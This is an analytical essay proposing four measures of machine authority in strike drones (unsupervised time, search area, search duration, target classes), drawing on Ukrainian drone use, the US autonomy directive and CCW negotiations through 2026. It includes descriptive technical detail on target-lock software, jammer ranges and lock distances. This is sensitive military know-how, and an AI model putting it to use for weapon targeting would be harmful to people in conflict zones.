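# Measuring machine authority in strike drones by unsupervised flight time, search area, search duration and target classes

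## How the decision to strike is divided between operator and drone

A strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that attacks a target by dropping a munition on it or by flying into it with an explosive charge. The war between Russia and Ukraine has made these drones a mass weapon. Ukraine built about two million drones of all kinds in 2024, most of them small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. This figure comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* by CSIS, a Washington research institute that interviewed Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for it. In 2024 Ukrainian forces also began to buy 10,000 drones with onboard artificial intelligence, equal to about half a percent of the number Ukraine built that year.

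The software's role varies considerably among strike drones. On some, it only keeps the aircraft on course over the last stretch towards an object the operator has pointed out. On others, it searches for a given kind of object and attacks what it finds. Machine authority is the extent to which people let the software decide what to hit, where and when.

The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to how much of the decision to strike a machine makes. Ukraine has no legal definition of the word, and CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use it for anything without a crew. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely throughout, so the machines had almost no authority over the decision to strike.

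### The steps of an attack

Suppose the target is a supply truck on a road behind the front. The table below lists the steps of the attack, from launch to detonation, and shows who or what carries out each step with each of three kinds of drone.

| Step | Piloted drone | Drone that follows a target lock | Drone that searches an area itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Crew | Crew | Crew, after entering where, how long and for what the drone may search |
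| Flight to the area | Pilot | Pilot, or autopilot on a stored route | Pilot, or autopilot on a stored route |
| Search | Pilot watches the video | Operator watches the video; software may highlight objects | Software examines the camera image |
| Recognition ("that is a truck") | Pilot | Operator, sometimes on the software's suggestion | Software |
| Choice of object ("that truck") | Pilot | Operator marks it on the screen | Software |
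| Final approach | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Detonation | Impact, or the pilot's command | Usually impact | Usually impact |

Real drones combine features from different columns, and the same aircraft may move from one column to another in mid-flight. The steps also differ in importance, and machine authority becomes substantial only when the software chooses which object to strike. Flying a stored route on autopilot, even for hours, involves no decision about the truck. Recognition software does not take over the decision either if it only draws a box around a vehicle and waits for the operator.

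After the operator chooses a target and marks it in the video, target lock software steers the drone toward it. The software stores what that patch of the picture looks like, finds the best match in the next frame, measures how far the match lies from the drone's line of flight, and adjusts the motors or control surfaces to close the gap, repeating the process many times a second. The simplest versions have no list of objects and will follow whatever the operator marks, whether a truck or a haystack. Onboard steering over the last stretch of flight, usually after a lock, is called terminal guidance. Ukrainian manufacturers sell it as a module smaller than a bar of soap, often a chip with its own software and sometimes a camera. CSIS estimates that 10 to 20 percent of attacks succeed without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent succeed with it, which largely explains the demand.

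A drone that searches for targets on its own also needs a store of examples. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, describes the process in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Kyiv news agency UNN. The onboard computer compares images from the camera with examples that someone uploaded beforehand, and steers towards the match. In his account, it does not understand the situation as an operator does. The drone therefore chooses only in a limited sense. The crew decides in advance that, for example, any object that looks sufficiently like a truck in a given place and at a given time may be hit, and the software selects the object.

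### Control links, and what happens when they fail

Why would anyone give up the last column's worth of decisions? Mostly because the operator's connection to the drone is fragile.

The operator and drone usually communicate by radio, with one channel carrying steering commands to the drone and another carrying video back. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth can weaken or block these signals. A jammer is a transmitter that deliberately blocks them by sending noise on the receiver's frequency. When the noise arrives stronger than the real signal, the receiver can no longer make out the message. A drone is most vulnerable when it is close to the jammer and far from its pilot. This is usually the case at the end of an attack, because defenders put jammers near the things they want to protect. A diving drone also drops behind trees and rising ground, which weaken or block its pilot's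 signal. Changing frequency helps for a time. CSIS describes a reconnaissance drone whose data link scans for another frequency when jamming blocks the current one.

Jammers can also drown out satellite navigation, so that the drone can no longer determine its position even though the operator may still have a perfect picture. Software can then compare the view below with a stored map. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses such a comparison for the final correction. If a drone is restricted to a search area, an error in its position also shifts the boundaries of that area.

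A fibre-optic link replaces the radio with a thin glass thread that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. Commands and video travel through the thread as light, so radio jamming does not affect them, and the pilot can see the video until impact. The spool adds weight, the thread's length limits the range, and the thread can snag or break. A satellite link relays signals between the drone and the operator even when hills or the horizon block a direct radio link. It needs a suitable terminal on the drone and a clear view of the sky, it adds some delay, and an enemy can still try to jam it because it uses radio.

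When the link to the operator fails, a purely piloted drone cannot continue its attack and will crash, hover or fly home, depending on its settings. If the operator has already locked onto the target, terminal guidance can finish the dive. The drone then takes over the steering but does not choose the target. If the link fails before anyone has found a target, only a drone with its own search and recognition can carry on. One expert whom UNN interviewed describes this last arrangement, in which the operator guides the drone to the target's area and the drone then searches for the target and identifies it independently. He thinks the operator will remain necessary in the short and medium term, partly because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may develop a fault on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

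How much authority the software needs depends largely on when the link fails. Fibre delays that failure, so the pilot keeps the decision to strike. Onboard search lets the drone continue after the link is lost, which moves the decision to the software. Avoiding detection is another motive for onboard search, besides jamming. According to UNN, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, reported that Russia uses drones with elements of artificial intelligence, and that such systems can make strike drones less visible to Ukrainian electronic intelligence.

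### Loitering munitions and one-way attack drones

The terms "one-way attack drone" and "loitering munition" do not describe how much authority the machine has, although they can sound as if they do. A one-way attack drone has a warhead built into the aircraft, so the attack destroys both. A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can wait in the air near its targets before it attacks. *Small drones, big problem*, the British campaign group Drone Wars' review of two studies, points out that not all one-way attack drones are loitering munitions. Iran's Shahed drones, as the review described them in 2023, fly to a predetermined point by satellite and inertial guidance and do not loiter.

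The loitering munition began as a weapon against air-defence radars. Drone Wars cites a Pentagon plan of the mid-1970s for cheap drones that would circle over a pre-programmed area until a radar began to transmit, and then dive into it. If the radar went silent, the drone would keep circling. The drone itself would search for and pick the target, using a very simple recognition test, whether a radar was transmitting. With later portable loitering munitions, a soldier launches a small aircraft that can stay up for about 15 minutes, watches its video, picks the target and steers the aircraft into it.

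Portable loitering munitions do not fit the description in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, which treats the whole category as autonomous. But its best example shows why waiting time matters once software controls the search. An American anti-radar missile has about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation, while an Israeli anti-radar drone can search for 2.5 hours. Both home in on radar emissions, but the drone has over thirty times as long to detect them.

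### Four measurements

Four measurements describe machine authority more exactly than these names can:

- Unsupervised time is the interval between the last moment at which a person could stop the attack and the impact.
- Search area is the ground within which the drone may itself choose an object to attack.
- Search duration is the time during which the drone may itself choose an object to attack.
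- The range of target classes is the set of categories of object, such as radars, trucks or people, that the software can recognise and attack.

Manufacturers and journalists most often give loiter time rather than any of these measures. Loiter time is how long a drone can stay in the air near its targets, whoever is choosing them. Some writers also include the flight out, as Brookings does by counting from launch to detonation. A drone might circle over a road for 40 minutes while an operator watches the video, then dive when the operator sees a truck and locks it. Its loiter time is 40 minutes, but its search duration is zero because the software could not have picked a target at any point. If the same airframe circled for 40 minutes with software that is allowed to attack any truck it recognises, its loiter time would be the same, but its search duration would be 40 minutes.

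Unsupervised time can also be short when search duration is long, or long when search duration is short. A drone that searches for 20 minutes over a working video link, with an operator who can call off the dive until the last two seconds, has a long search duration but a very short unsupervised time. A drone that flies for five hours to fixed coordinates with no link has an unsupervised time of five hours and a search duration of zero. The two drones raise different concerns because the first may pick the wrong object, while the second will hit the chosen spot even if a bus has since stopped there.

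### Design limit, mission setting and observed use

Each of the four measurements can have three values for the same drone. The design limit is what the drone can do. The mission setting is what its operators allowed on a given flight. Observed use is what someone has documented it doing.

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer builds a drone that can search for up to 60 minutes and recognise eight classes of vehicle. A crew sends it out with permission to attack only trucks, for 10 minutes, along five kilometres of road. A video later shows it hitting a truck four minutes after the search began. The search duration can correctly be given as 60 minutes (what the drone can do), 10 minutes (what the crew allowed) or 4 minutes (what happened). Comparing the 4 minutes from one drone with the 60 from its successor would suggest a fifteenfold increase where there may have been none. Drones therefore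 have to be compared within the same layer.

The three layers also have different weaknesses as evidence. Design limits often come from sellers, who have reason to overstate them. Mission settings are usually secret. Observed use is the strongest evidence, but it only establishes a minimum, since a drone may have searched for an hour without anyone filming it. Sometimes outsiders cannot even establish who chose the target. In March 2020, drones that may have included an autonomous quadcopter attacked a convoy in Libya, and Brookings acknowledges that it is hard to say definitively whether a machine made the decision to kill. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who studied 24 loitering munitions, write in a passage quoted by Drone Wars that outsiders would have difficulty knowing whether anyone had automated the operator's final check.

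### The American definition

No internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon exists. The nearest thing to a common reference point is the U.S. Department of Defense's definition. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the international debate has widely used the wording the department adopted in 2012. The current version, in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can override still counts if it can select and engage targets without that intervention. The 2012 text said "human operator". The 2023 text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning hardly changes.

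A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive expressly includes weapons that use terminal guidance to reach a selected target. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. An operator who tells a drone to attack trucks along a road has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, and the drone is an autonomous weapon even if he watches it throughout the flight. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones, so it does not cover a piloted drone, at least where the drone is itself the munition. A drone piloted through a fibre-optic cable closely resembles a wire-guided munition.

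"Can select" in one definition refers to the limit of a drone's design, whereas "intended to" in the other is closer to the setting chosen for a mission. A drone with both a lock mode and a search mode might therefore seem to meet either definition, depending on which mode is in use. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous when it decides which projects need senior approval.

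This wording may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Secretary that he was concerned a rapid revision might limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update and observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

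One provision of the 2023 directive shows how much the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on quantities. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch, with nobody watching. The directive still classifies them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view will be those the operator selected. Whether that condition holds depends on how much ground the seeker covers, how long it searches, and how many other objects it would accept as targets. The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or get further input from the operator, but it sets no numerical limit on the time or the area.

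## Why time, area and target type rather than levels of autonomy

Military writers usually describe a machine's share in a decision as a level of autonomy. The most familiar scale has three levels, defined by a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target and attacking it. With a human in the loop, the machine attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the machine has started. The U.S. directive has roughly parallel categories of semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and autonomous weapons without a supervisor.

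In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, drew up a numbered scale of ten levels of automation that later writers have often borrowed. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

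### Two drones on one rung

Suppose a pilot flies a drone to within sight of three parked tanks and hands over to the software just as jamming cuts the link. The software picks one tank and dives, which takes 20 seconds. Another crew sends a drone across the front with no link at all and lets it hunt for vehicles for half an hour. In both cases the software picks the object and nobody can call off the attack, so both drones are at the "out of the loop" level. Both are also autonomous weapon systems under the American definition. The table lists invented but plausible values for both drones.

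| | Drone that dives on one of three tanks | Drone that hunts for half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rung | Human out of the loop | Human out of the loop |
| Unsupervised time | 20 seconds | Up to about 30 minutes |
| Search area | 0.04 km² (200 by 200 metres in view at the handover) | 20 km² |
| Search duration | A second or two | 30 minutes |
| Target classes | Tanks | Tanks and trucks |

The hunting drone flies unsupervised for about 90 times as long as the pilot's drone and searches about 500 times the area. The pilot saw the tanks and the ground around them moments before the impact. The hunting drone's crew knew at best what was on the roads at launch, and a farmer's truck that turns onto one of those roads 15 minutes later may become a target.

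If the pilot had marked one particular tank before the link failed, the drone could have been placed at either end of the ladder of autonomy levels. The U.S. Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, which puts the human in the loop. An analyst who goes by the chance to intervene would say the human was out of the loop, because nobody could stop the dive.

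Governments can also redefine the highest level of autonomy. British military doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", and declared that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect that the definition served a political aim. It would be harder to use a definition to hide that a drone searches for half an hour without supervision.

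Still, there is a good case for levels of autonomy. A commander can learn three levels in a minute. A procurement rule needs a threshold above which a project goes to senior officials, and the American categories supply one. Levels also show whether any person judged the particular object to be a proper target, which a count of seconds may seem to leave out. Someone who thinks a machine should never make that judgement would object to a two-second search as much as to a half-hour one.

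The measurements preserve the distinction that this last argument needs. A search duration above zero means that the software may pick the object, and unsupervised time shows whether a supervisor could still have stopped the attack. A reader can therefore work out a drone's level of autonomy from the measurements, but not the reverse. The car industry had the same difficulty with its levels of automated driving. Cars at levels 4 and 5 both drive without human help, but a level 4 car does so only under stated conditions, such as within a mapped district.

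Measuring time, area and target type misses a distinction that levels of autonomy capture. The lower levels of a ten-level scale separate software that offers a person many options from software that offers only one. Under the newer measures, an operator who approves every box the software draws has a search duration of zero, although the software has done most of the choosing.

### From human control to limits on use

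For years diplomats argued over whether weapons must remain under "meaningful human control". Heather Roff, cited by Lundgren and Wood, has called this a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table. It served that purpose, but it gave engineers and officers little practical guidance.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), divides human control into three kinds of practical measures. The first limits the types of target a weapon may be used against, how long it may be used and over what area. The second controls the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out. The third, and the only one that levels of autonomy describe, is supervision by people who can step in.

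In its 2021 position, the ICRC turned this analysis into a proposal for new law. It called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and on those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on target types, duration, geographical scope, scale and situations of use. Bode and Watts applied the same idea to loitering munitions in 2023. After surveying 24 of them, they recommended that states control how long and over how large an area such weapons may search and attack automatically.

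International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, requires whoever plans an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh the likely harm to civilians. A person who does this in advance is making a judgement about a place over a period of time. The larger the place and the longer the period, the more can change before the weapon strikes.

The type of target affects how quickly that judgement goes out of date. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that become military through their use, purpose or location. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A drone that still counts the bus as a target will then hit civilians. A tank remains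 a military object for the whole half hour, so a long search for tanks is less risky in this way than one for buses. This is another reason to keep the measurements separate, since a 30-minute search can be tolerable for one target class and reckless for another.

The ICRC does not want autonomous weapons to search for people at all. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violating the law, because the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also fears that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

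### The United Nations expert group's text

States have discussed the matter since the 2010s, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026, a CCW Group of Governmental Experts worked on "elements of an instrument". The group had to reach consensus without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on.

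The *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS (18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a person has set the target's parameters, so the hunting drone is a LAWS under this description, as it is under the American definition.

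The December draft then lists measures by which states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One is to make sure that the people responsible for the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the scale of the operation. Scale covers the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously. Another measure would confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects. Others would prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and would require either that people can deactivate it in time or that it neutralises itself.

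Three of the four measurements in an authority profile, which lists a drone's four values side by side, thus correspond to items that diplomats from rival powers had provisionally accepted. The fourth, unsupervised time, has no item of its own. The closest is the provision on timely deactivation, but it accepts a self-destruct mechanism as an alternative, so a drone could satisfy it and still fly for an hour with no one able to intervene. The number of engagements is a further quantity, more useful for an aircraft that drops several bombs than for one that destroys itself.

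The wording is weak in other respects. It uses "should" where the draft's prohibitions use "It is prohibited", and the limits on scale are one of several ways to keep the effects under control. The draft gives no units or thresholds. A crew that confines a drone to 20 square kilometres for half an hour and one that confines it to a province for ten hours have both limited its area and duration. The duty to anticipate the effects separates the two cases, but each state would interpret that duty for itself.

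Outsiders cannot check a limit that has no number. There is a case for leaving numbers out, because a single figure, such as half an hour, would be too strict over open sea or too lax over a town. The ICRC's own draft clauses of August 2026 contain no figures either. But states could at least agree on what to record (minutes of search, square kilometres, the list of target classes) before they agree on the limits.

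### What happened to the list in 2026

The December draft was provisional, and no part of it had consensus until the group agreed on the whole text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants at a January consultation complained that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had been removed. By July that language was back, which the ICRC welcomed, but the limit to military objectives by nature had been dropped. The ICRC traces that limit to the December clause on military objects, although the clause does not contain the words "by nature". The July draft still had four specific measures on human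 control, and the ICRC asked for its own clause to come directly after the second. In December, the second measure was the list of target types, duration and area, which suggests, but does not prove, that the list was still there in July.

On 3 September the chair explained his last full revision. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript, he had split one provision in two because some delegations considered its opening the essential part, and kept the rest because many others thought it indispensable. His account would fit the December clause on scale, which states a general duty and then the list, but he did not read out the wording. He then moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening.

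The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, several governments objected to what had been lost in the final negotiations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records Austria's complaint about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, by a few delegations. France said the limits on a system's power to modify its own mission parameters were among the missing elements. Panama said the text lacked measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Panama's complaint could well cover the list of quantities, but none of the three governments mentioned the list by name. It is safest to cite the list as the provisional text of December 2025, not as language that states adopted in September.

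The definition also changed. The agreed version that Lundgren and Wood quote requires the system to be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft had said only that non-lethal use did not exclude a weapon from the definition. The difference hardly matters for strike drones, because a warhead that can destroy a truck can kill its driver.

### Governments and the Review Conference

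Support for negotiations grew while the rolling text got shorter. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly then called on the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

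At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria and South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate. Panama wanted a new protocol with prohibitions and specific regulations. Switzerland sought a legally binding instrument but would accept a combination of binding and political commitments. France could imagine a negotiating mandate but would settle for whatever could command consensus.

Russia, one of the two countries whose drones supply most of the evidence on machine authority, took the opposite view. It considers existing humanitarian law fully applicable to these weapons, sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and wants each state to decide for itself what form human control should take.

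The United States said the remaining work was mainly to explain how existing rules apply, and asked for a mandate of several years with more annual sessions. India also favoured continued deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention without saying whether they should be binding. Britain, Japan and South Korea emphasised keeping everyone in the same forum. Only Russia said outright that existing law suffices, and not all of these governments hold that view.

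The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of the 21st. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference did not give a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the participants settled on "develop". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

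Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. According to Anews, the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate".

The experts may return to duration, area and target types, and they are free to add numerical limits. Unless they finish early, any common limit is about two years away, and it may be voluntary. In the meantime, drone makers and armies will bring out new versions without an agreed numerical limit.

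### A base definition with added terms

Neither diplomats nor scholars have agreed on a single definition. Lundgren and Wood, in a draft dated 3 November 2026, propose to stop looking for one. They see a definition of a man-made thing as a tool that should be judged by how well it serves a given purpose. They start from the widely accepted definition, using the American directive's wording as an example, and find it far too broad to stand alone. It covers anti-radar missiles, missile interceptors and landmines, which have existed for decades. Read literally, it also covers a combat dog and a propaganda chatbot that chooses which people to write to.

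Stricter definitions fail in another way. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's 2022 definition requires an autonomous weapon to be able to change its own internal states, and allows that it may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that an army could not lawfully deploy such a weapon, because nobody could test it adequately beforehand. If they are right, anyone who accepts the definition has already decided that autonomous weapons are illegal. Changes of internal state may not all be as drastic as they assume, since ordinary software changes its state all the time, but their warning against settling a dispute by definition is sound.

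Their own base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, once activated and if they function properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes animals such as dogs, and the condition about functioning means the rules still apply to a broken weapon. Writers can add terms to this base to suit their purpose. The main ones are the weapon's level of autonomy, including any ability to learn during use; the functions it can perform autonomously, from finding a target to assessing the damage; whether its designers meant it to be lethal; and whether it attacks people or objects. Six narrower additions cover mobility and defensive use, swarms, explosive or other physical force, electronic warfare, cyber attacks and propaganda.

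The list includes neither time nor area. The target set appears only as a choice between people and objects, so a drone that attacks radars falls into the same class as one that attacks any vehicle. Levels of autonomy also remain, since a refined definition is to state "autonomy of level n" and its writer has to explain what the levels mean.

Lundgren and Wood's term for functions improves on a plain ladder of autonomy levels. They observe that software which tracks a target a person has already identified is much less troubling than software which finds the target and then hands it to a person to track. A single level for the whole weapon would hide that difference. But the scheme as it stands would give the same refined definition to two drones with the same functions, even if one searches for two seconds and the other for half an hour, like the pair in the table.

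The two missing terms, search duration and search area, would distinguish a landmine from an anti-radar missile. A landmine can wait for years, but only for whatever comes within a few steps of it, while an anti-radar missile searches a far larger area for a few minutes. Both satisfy the base definition, and both may be placed at the highest level on a scale of autonomy. No single level can express the difference between them, because one searches for longer and the other searches a larger area. Lundgren and Wood say that their catalogue is incomplete and invite others to extend it. With the two terms added, the hunting drone could be described as an anti-materiel weapon system that can identify, select and engage tanks and trucks, for up to 30 minutes, within 20 square kilometres, without human input at the time.

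## Unsupervised flight time before impact

Unsupervised flight time starts when people can no longer stop the attack and ends when the drone hits. Stopping the attack means sending any command that keeps the warhead from going off at the target, whether by making the drone turn away, cut its motors, blow up early or disarm itself. An operator who has a working link but chooses not to send such a command is still supervising the drone.

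### Where the clock starts

Unsupervised flight time depends on when the link fails, so it can be much shorter or longer than the time from lock to impact. Manufacturers publish the distance at which their software can lock, but that distance doesn't show when the link will fail. A drone that locks onto a parked truck from 1,000 metres and closes at 20 metres per second hits it 50 seconds later. If the link fails well after the lock, the unsupervised time is much less than 50 seconds, and if it fails well before, the time is much more.

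| What happens to the link | Lock to impact | Unsupervised time |
|---|---|---|
| Holds until impact | 50 s | Near zero |
| Fails 300 m from the truck | 50 s | 15 s |
| Fails at the moment of the lock | 50 s | 50 s |
| Fails two minutes before the software makes its own lock | 50 s | 170 s |

In the first three rows, the operator locked onto the target. He must have had a working link at that moment, so the drone flew unsupervised for at most the time from lock to impact. In the last row, the software locked on with nobody connected, so the time from lock to impact leaves out the two minutes it spent searching.

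*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (New York Times, 2025) describes a test that belongs in the first row. A pilot testing Underdog, an add-on guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, locked onto a car less than a mile away and took his hands off the controller. The drone dived until it had almost reached the windshield, when he took back control and turned it away. The software flew nearly the whole dive, but the unsupervised time was close to zero because the pilot could still intervene. If a jammer had cut the link at the start, the module would have flown the dive unsupervised.

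Unsupervised time should therefore be measured for each flight, since a module's design sets only the maximum. The link matters in the same way when software picks the target. The full New York Times article, reposted on a wiki as *Ukranian Drones*, includes an interview with the founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company. He says its quadcopters can attack soldiers with or without a person in the loop. Pilots can abort an attack that the software has chosen, but only while communications work. It is unclear whether any of these drones has yet attacked alone after losing its link.

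The 300 metres in the second row is a realistic figure. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers block signals within roughly 200 to 300 metres, which a drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses in 10 to 15 seconds. If such a jammer is the only obstacle and the pilot can override the lock, unsupervised time is the same whether he locks from 500 metres or from two kilometres. Lock distance does matter when a hill or a stronger jammer cuts the link further out.

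### From distance to seconds

For a locked target the calculation is a single division:

unsupervised time = distance to the target at the last possible intervention ÷ closing speed

At 20 metres per second, a drone flies 500 metres in 25 seconds and two kilometres in 100 seconds. The distance is the length of the path the drone flies, so a curved approach takes longer than a straight one.

Closing speed is how fast the gap between the drone and its target shrinks, and it equals the drone's own speed only if the target is standing still. Small multicopters reach about 70 miles per hour, or 31 metres per second. If a truck drives away at 80 kilometres per hour (22 metres per second), the gap shrinks by only 9 metres per second, and a drone that starts 1,000 metres behind needs about 110 seconds to reach it. If the truck drives towards the drone, the same distance takes 19 seconds. A drone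 that flies at 20 metres per second would never catch the departing truck. CSIS points out that a chase from behind gives a human pilot more time to react. But once the link has failed, the pilot can't intervene, so a longer chase means a longer unsupervised flight.

The camera limits how far away a drone can lock onto a target. A drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes unreliable when the target fills only a few pixels (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). At 500 metres, a camera 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view takes in a strip of ground 1,000 metres across, so a six-metre truck covers about four pixels. At two kilometres, the truck covers about one. Locking on from farther away therefore requires a lens with a narrower field of view or a higher-resolution sensor, and usually costs more.

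### What can change before impact

A person walking at about 1.5 metres per second covers 38 metres in 25 seconds, 150 metres in 100 seconds and 900 metres in ten minutes. Whether these distances matter depends on how far the warhead can kill. DroneXL (2026) gives the payload of one Ukrainian FPV drone as 1 to 4 kilograms, but that distance cannot be worked out from weight alone because it also depends on the warhead's casing and any obstacles.

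If, purely for illustration, a warhead endangers people within 10 metres, someone standing just outside that circle can walk to its centre in under seven seconds. To be sure that nobody on foot will be inside the circle when the drone arrives 25 seconds later, a pilot would have to see an empty circle with a radius of 48 metres, which is the warhead's 10 metres plus 38 metres of walking. That is about 0.7 hectares, more than twenty times the area the warhead endangers. For a ten-minute flight, the empty circle would need a radius of 910 metres and would cover 2.6 square kilometres, far more than a pilot can check just before an attack.

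These figures are upper limits for people on foot, because most people are not walking straight towards the target, and a target in an empty field may have nobody near it. The figures can be too low on a road, where a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 350 metres in 25 seconds.

A lock on a moving target adds a further difficulty because the place of the explosion moves too. In 25 seconds, a truck at 80 kilometres per hour travels 556 metres, perhaps from an open road into a village, with the drone following it. The pilot checked the truck's surroundings at the start of those 25 seconds and doesn't know what is around it at impact. The software may also switch its lock to another object on the way. NORDA's test involved a lone car in daylight, which is much easier to follow than a vehicle that weaves through traffic or passes a row of parked cars.

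Unsupervised flight time measures how old the last human judgement is at impact, whatever the weapon. The other three measurements are needed to show whether software chose the object. A shell may fly for 40 seconds, longer than many locked drones, and the gunner cannot recall it, yet nobody calls it autonomous. But an ordinary shell falls near the point at which the gunner aimed it, so he can at least judge that point in advance, while a drone that follows a truck explodes in a place nobody has judged.

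### TFL-1 and Bumblebee

The Fourth Law, a company in Kyiv, makes TFL-1, a camera and small computer board that fit on the front of an ordinary FPV drone. According to Hubina's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025), the company first showed it publicly in July 2025. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of Ukraine's 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade, said in Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* that his brigade had already been flying it since March.

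The pilot flips one switch to lock onto the target, and a neural network repeatedly redraws the target's outline during the dive. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the company's founder, told The Kyiv Independent for *AI drones in Ukraine* that the outline helps track a vehicle driving through shadow or behind trees, where software that compares only patches of pixels tends to lose it.

Reports differ on how far from the target the software takes over. According to a company release that Litnarovych covered for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, it controls the final 500 metres. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the French newspaper Le Monde, put the distance at 400 to 500 metres and quoted a soldier who had seen the module track a moving target from 400. By July 2026, The Fourth Law and the manufacturer TAF Industries had certified a drone with TFL-1 built in, and DroneXL reported that an operator could mark a target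 from up to 1,000 metres away, even one moving at 80 kilometres per hour. The module's range may have doubled in a year, or 500 metres may be where the software usually takes over and 1,000 metres the furthest point at which it can. It is also unclear whether the pilot can cancel the dive after the lock, so both distances give only upper limits on unsupervised flight.

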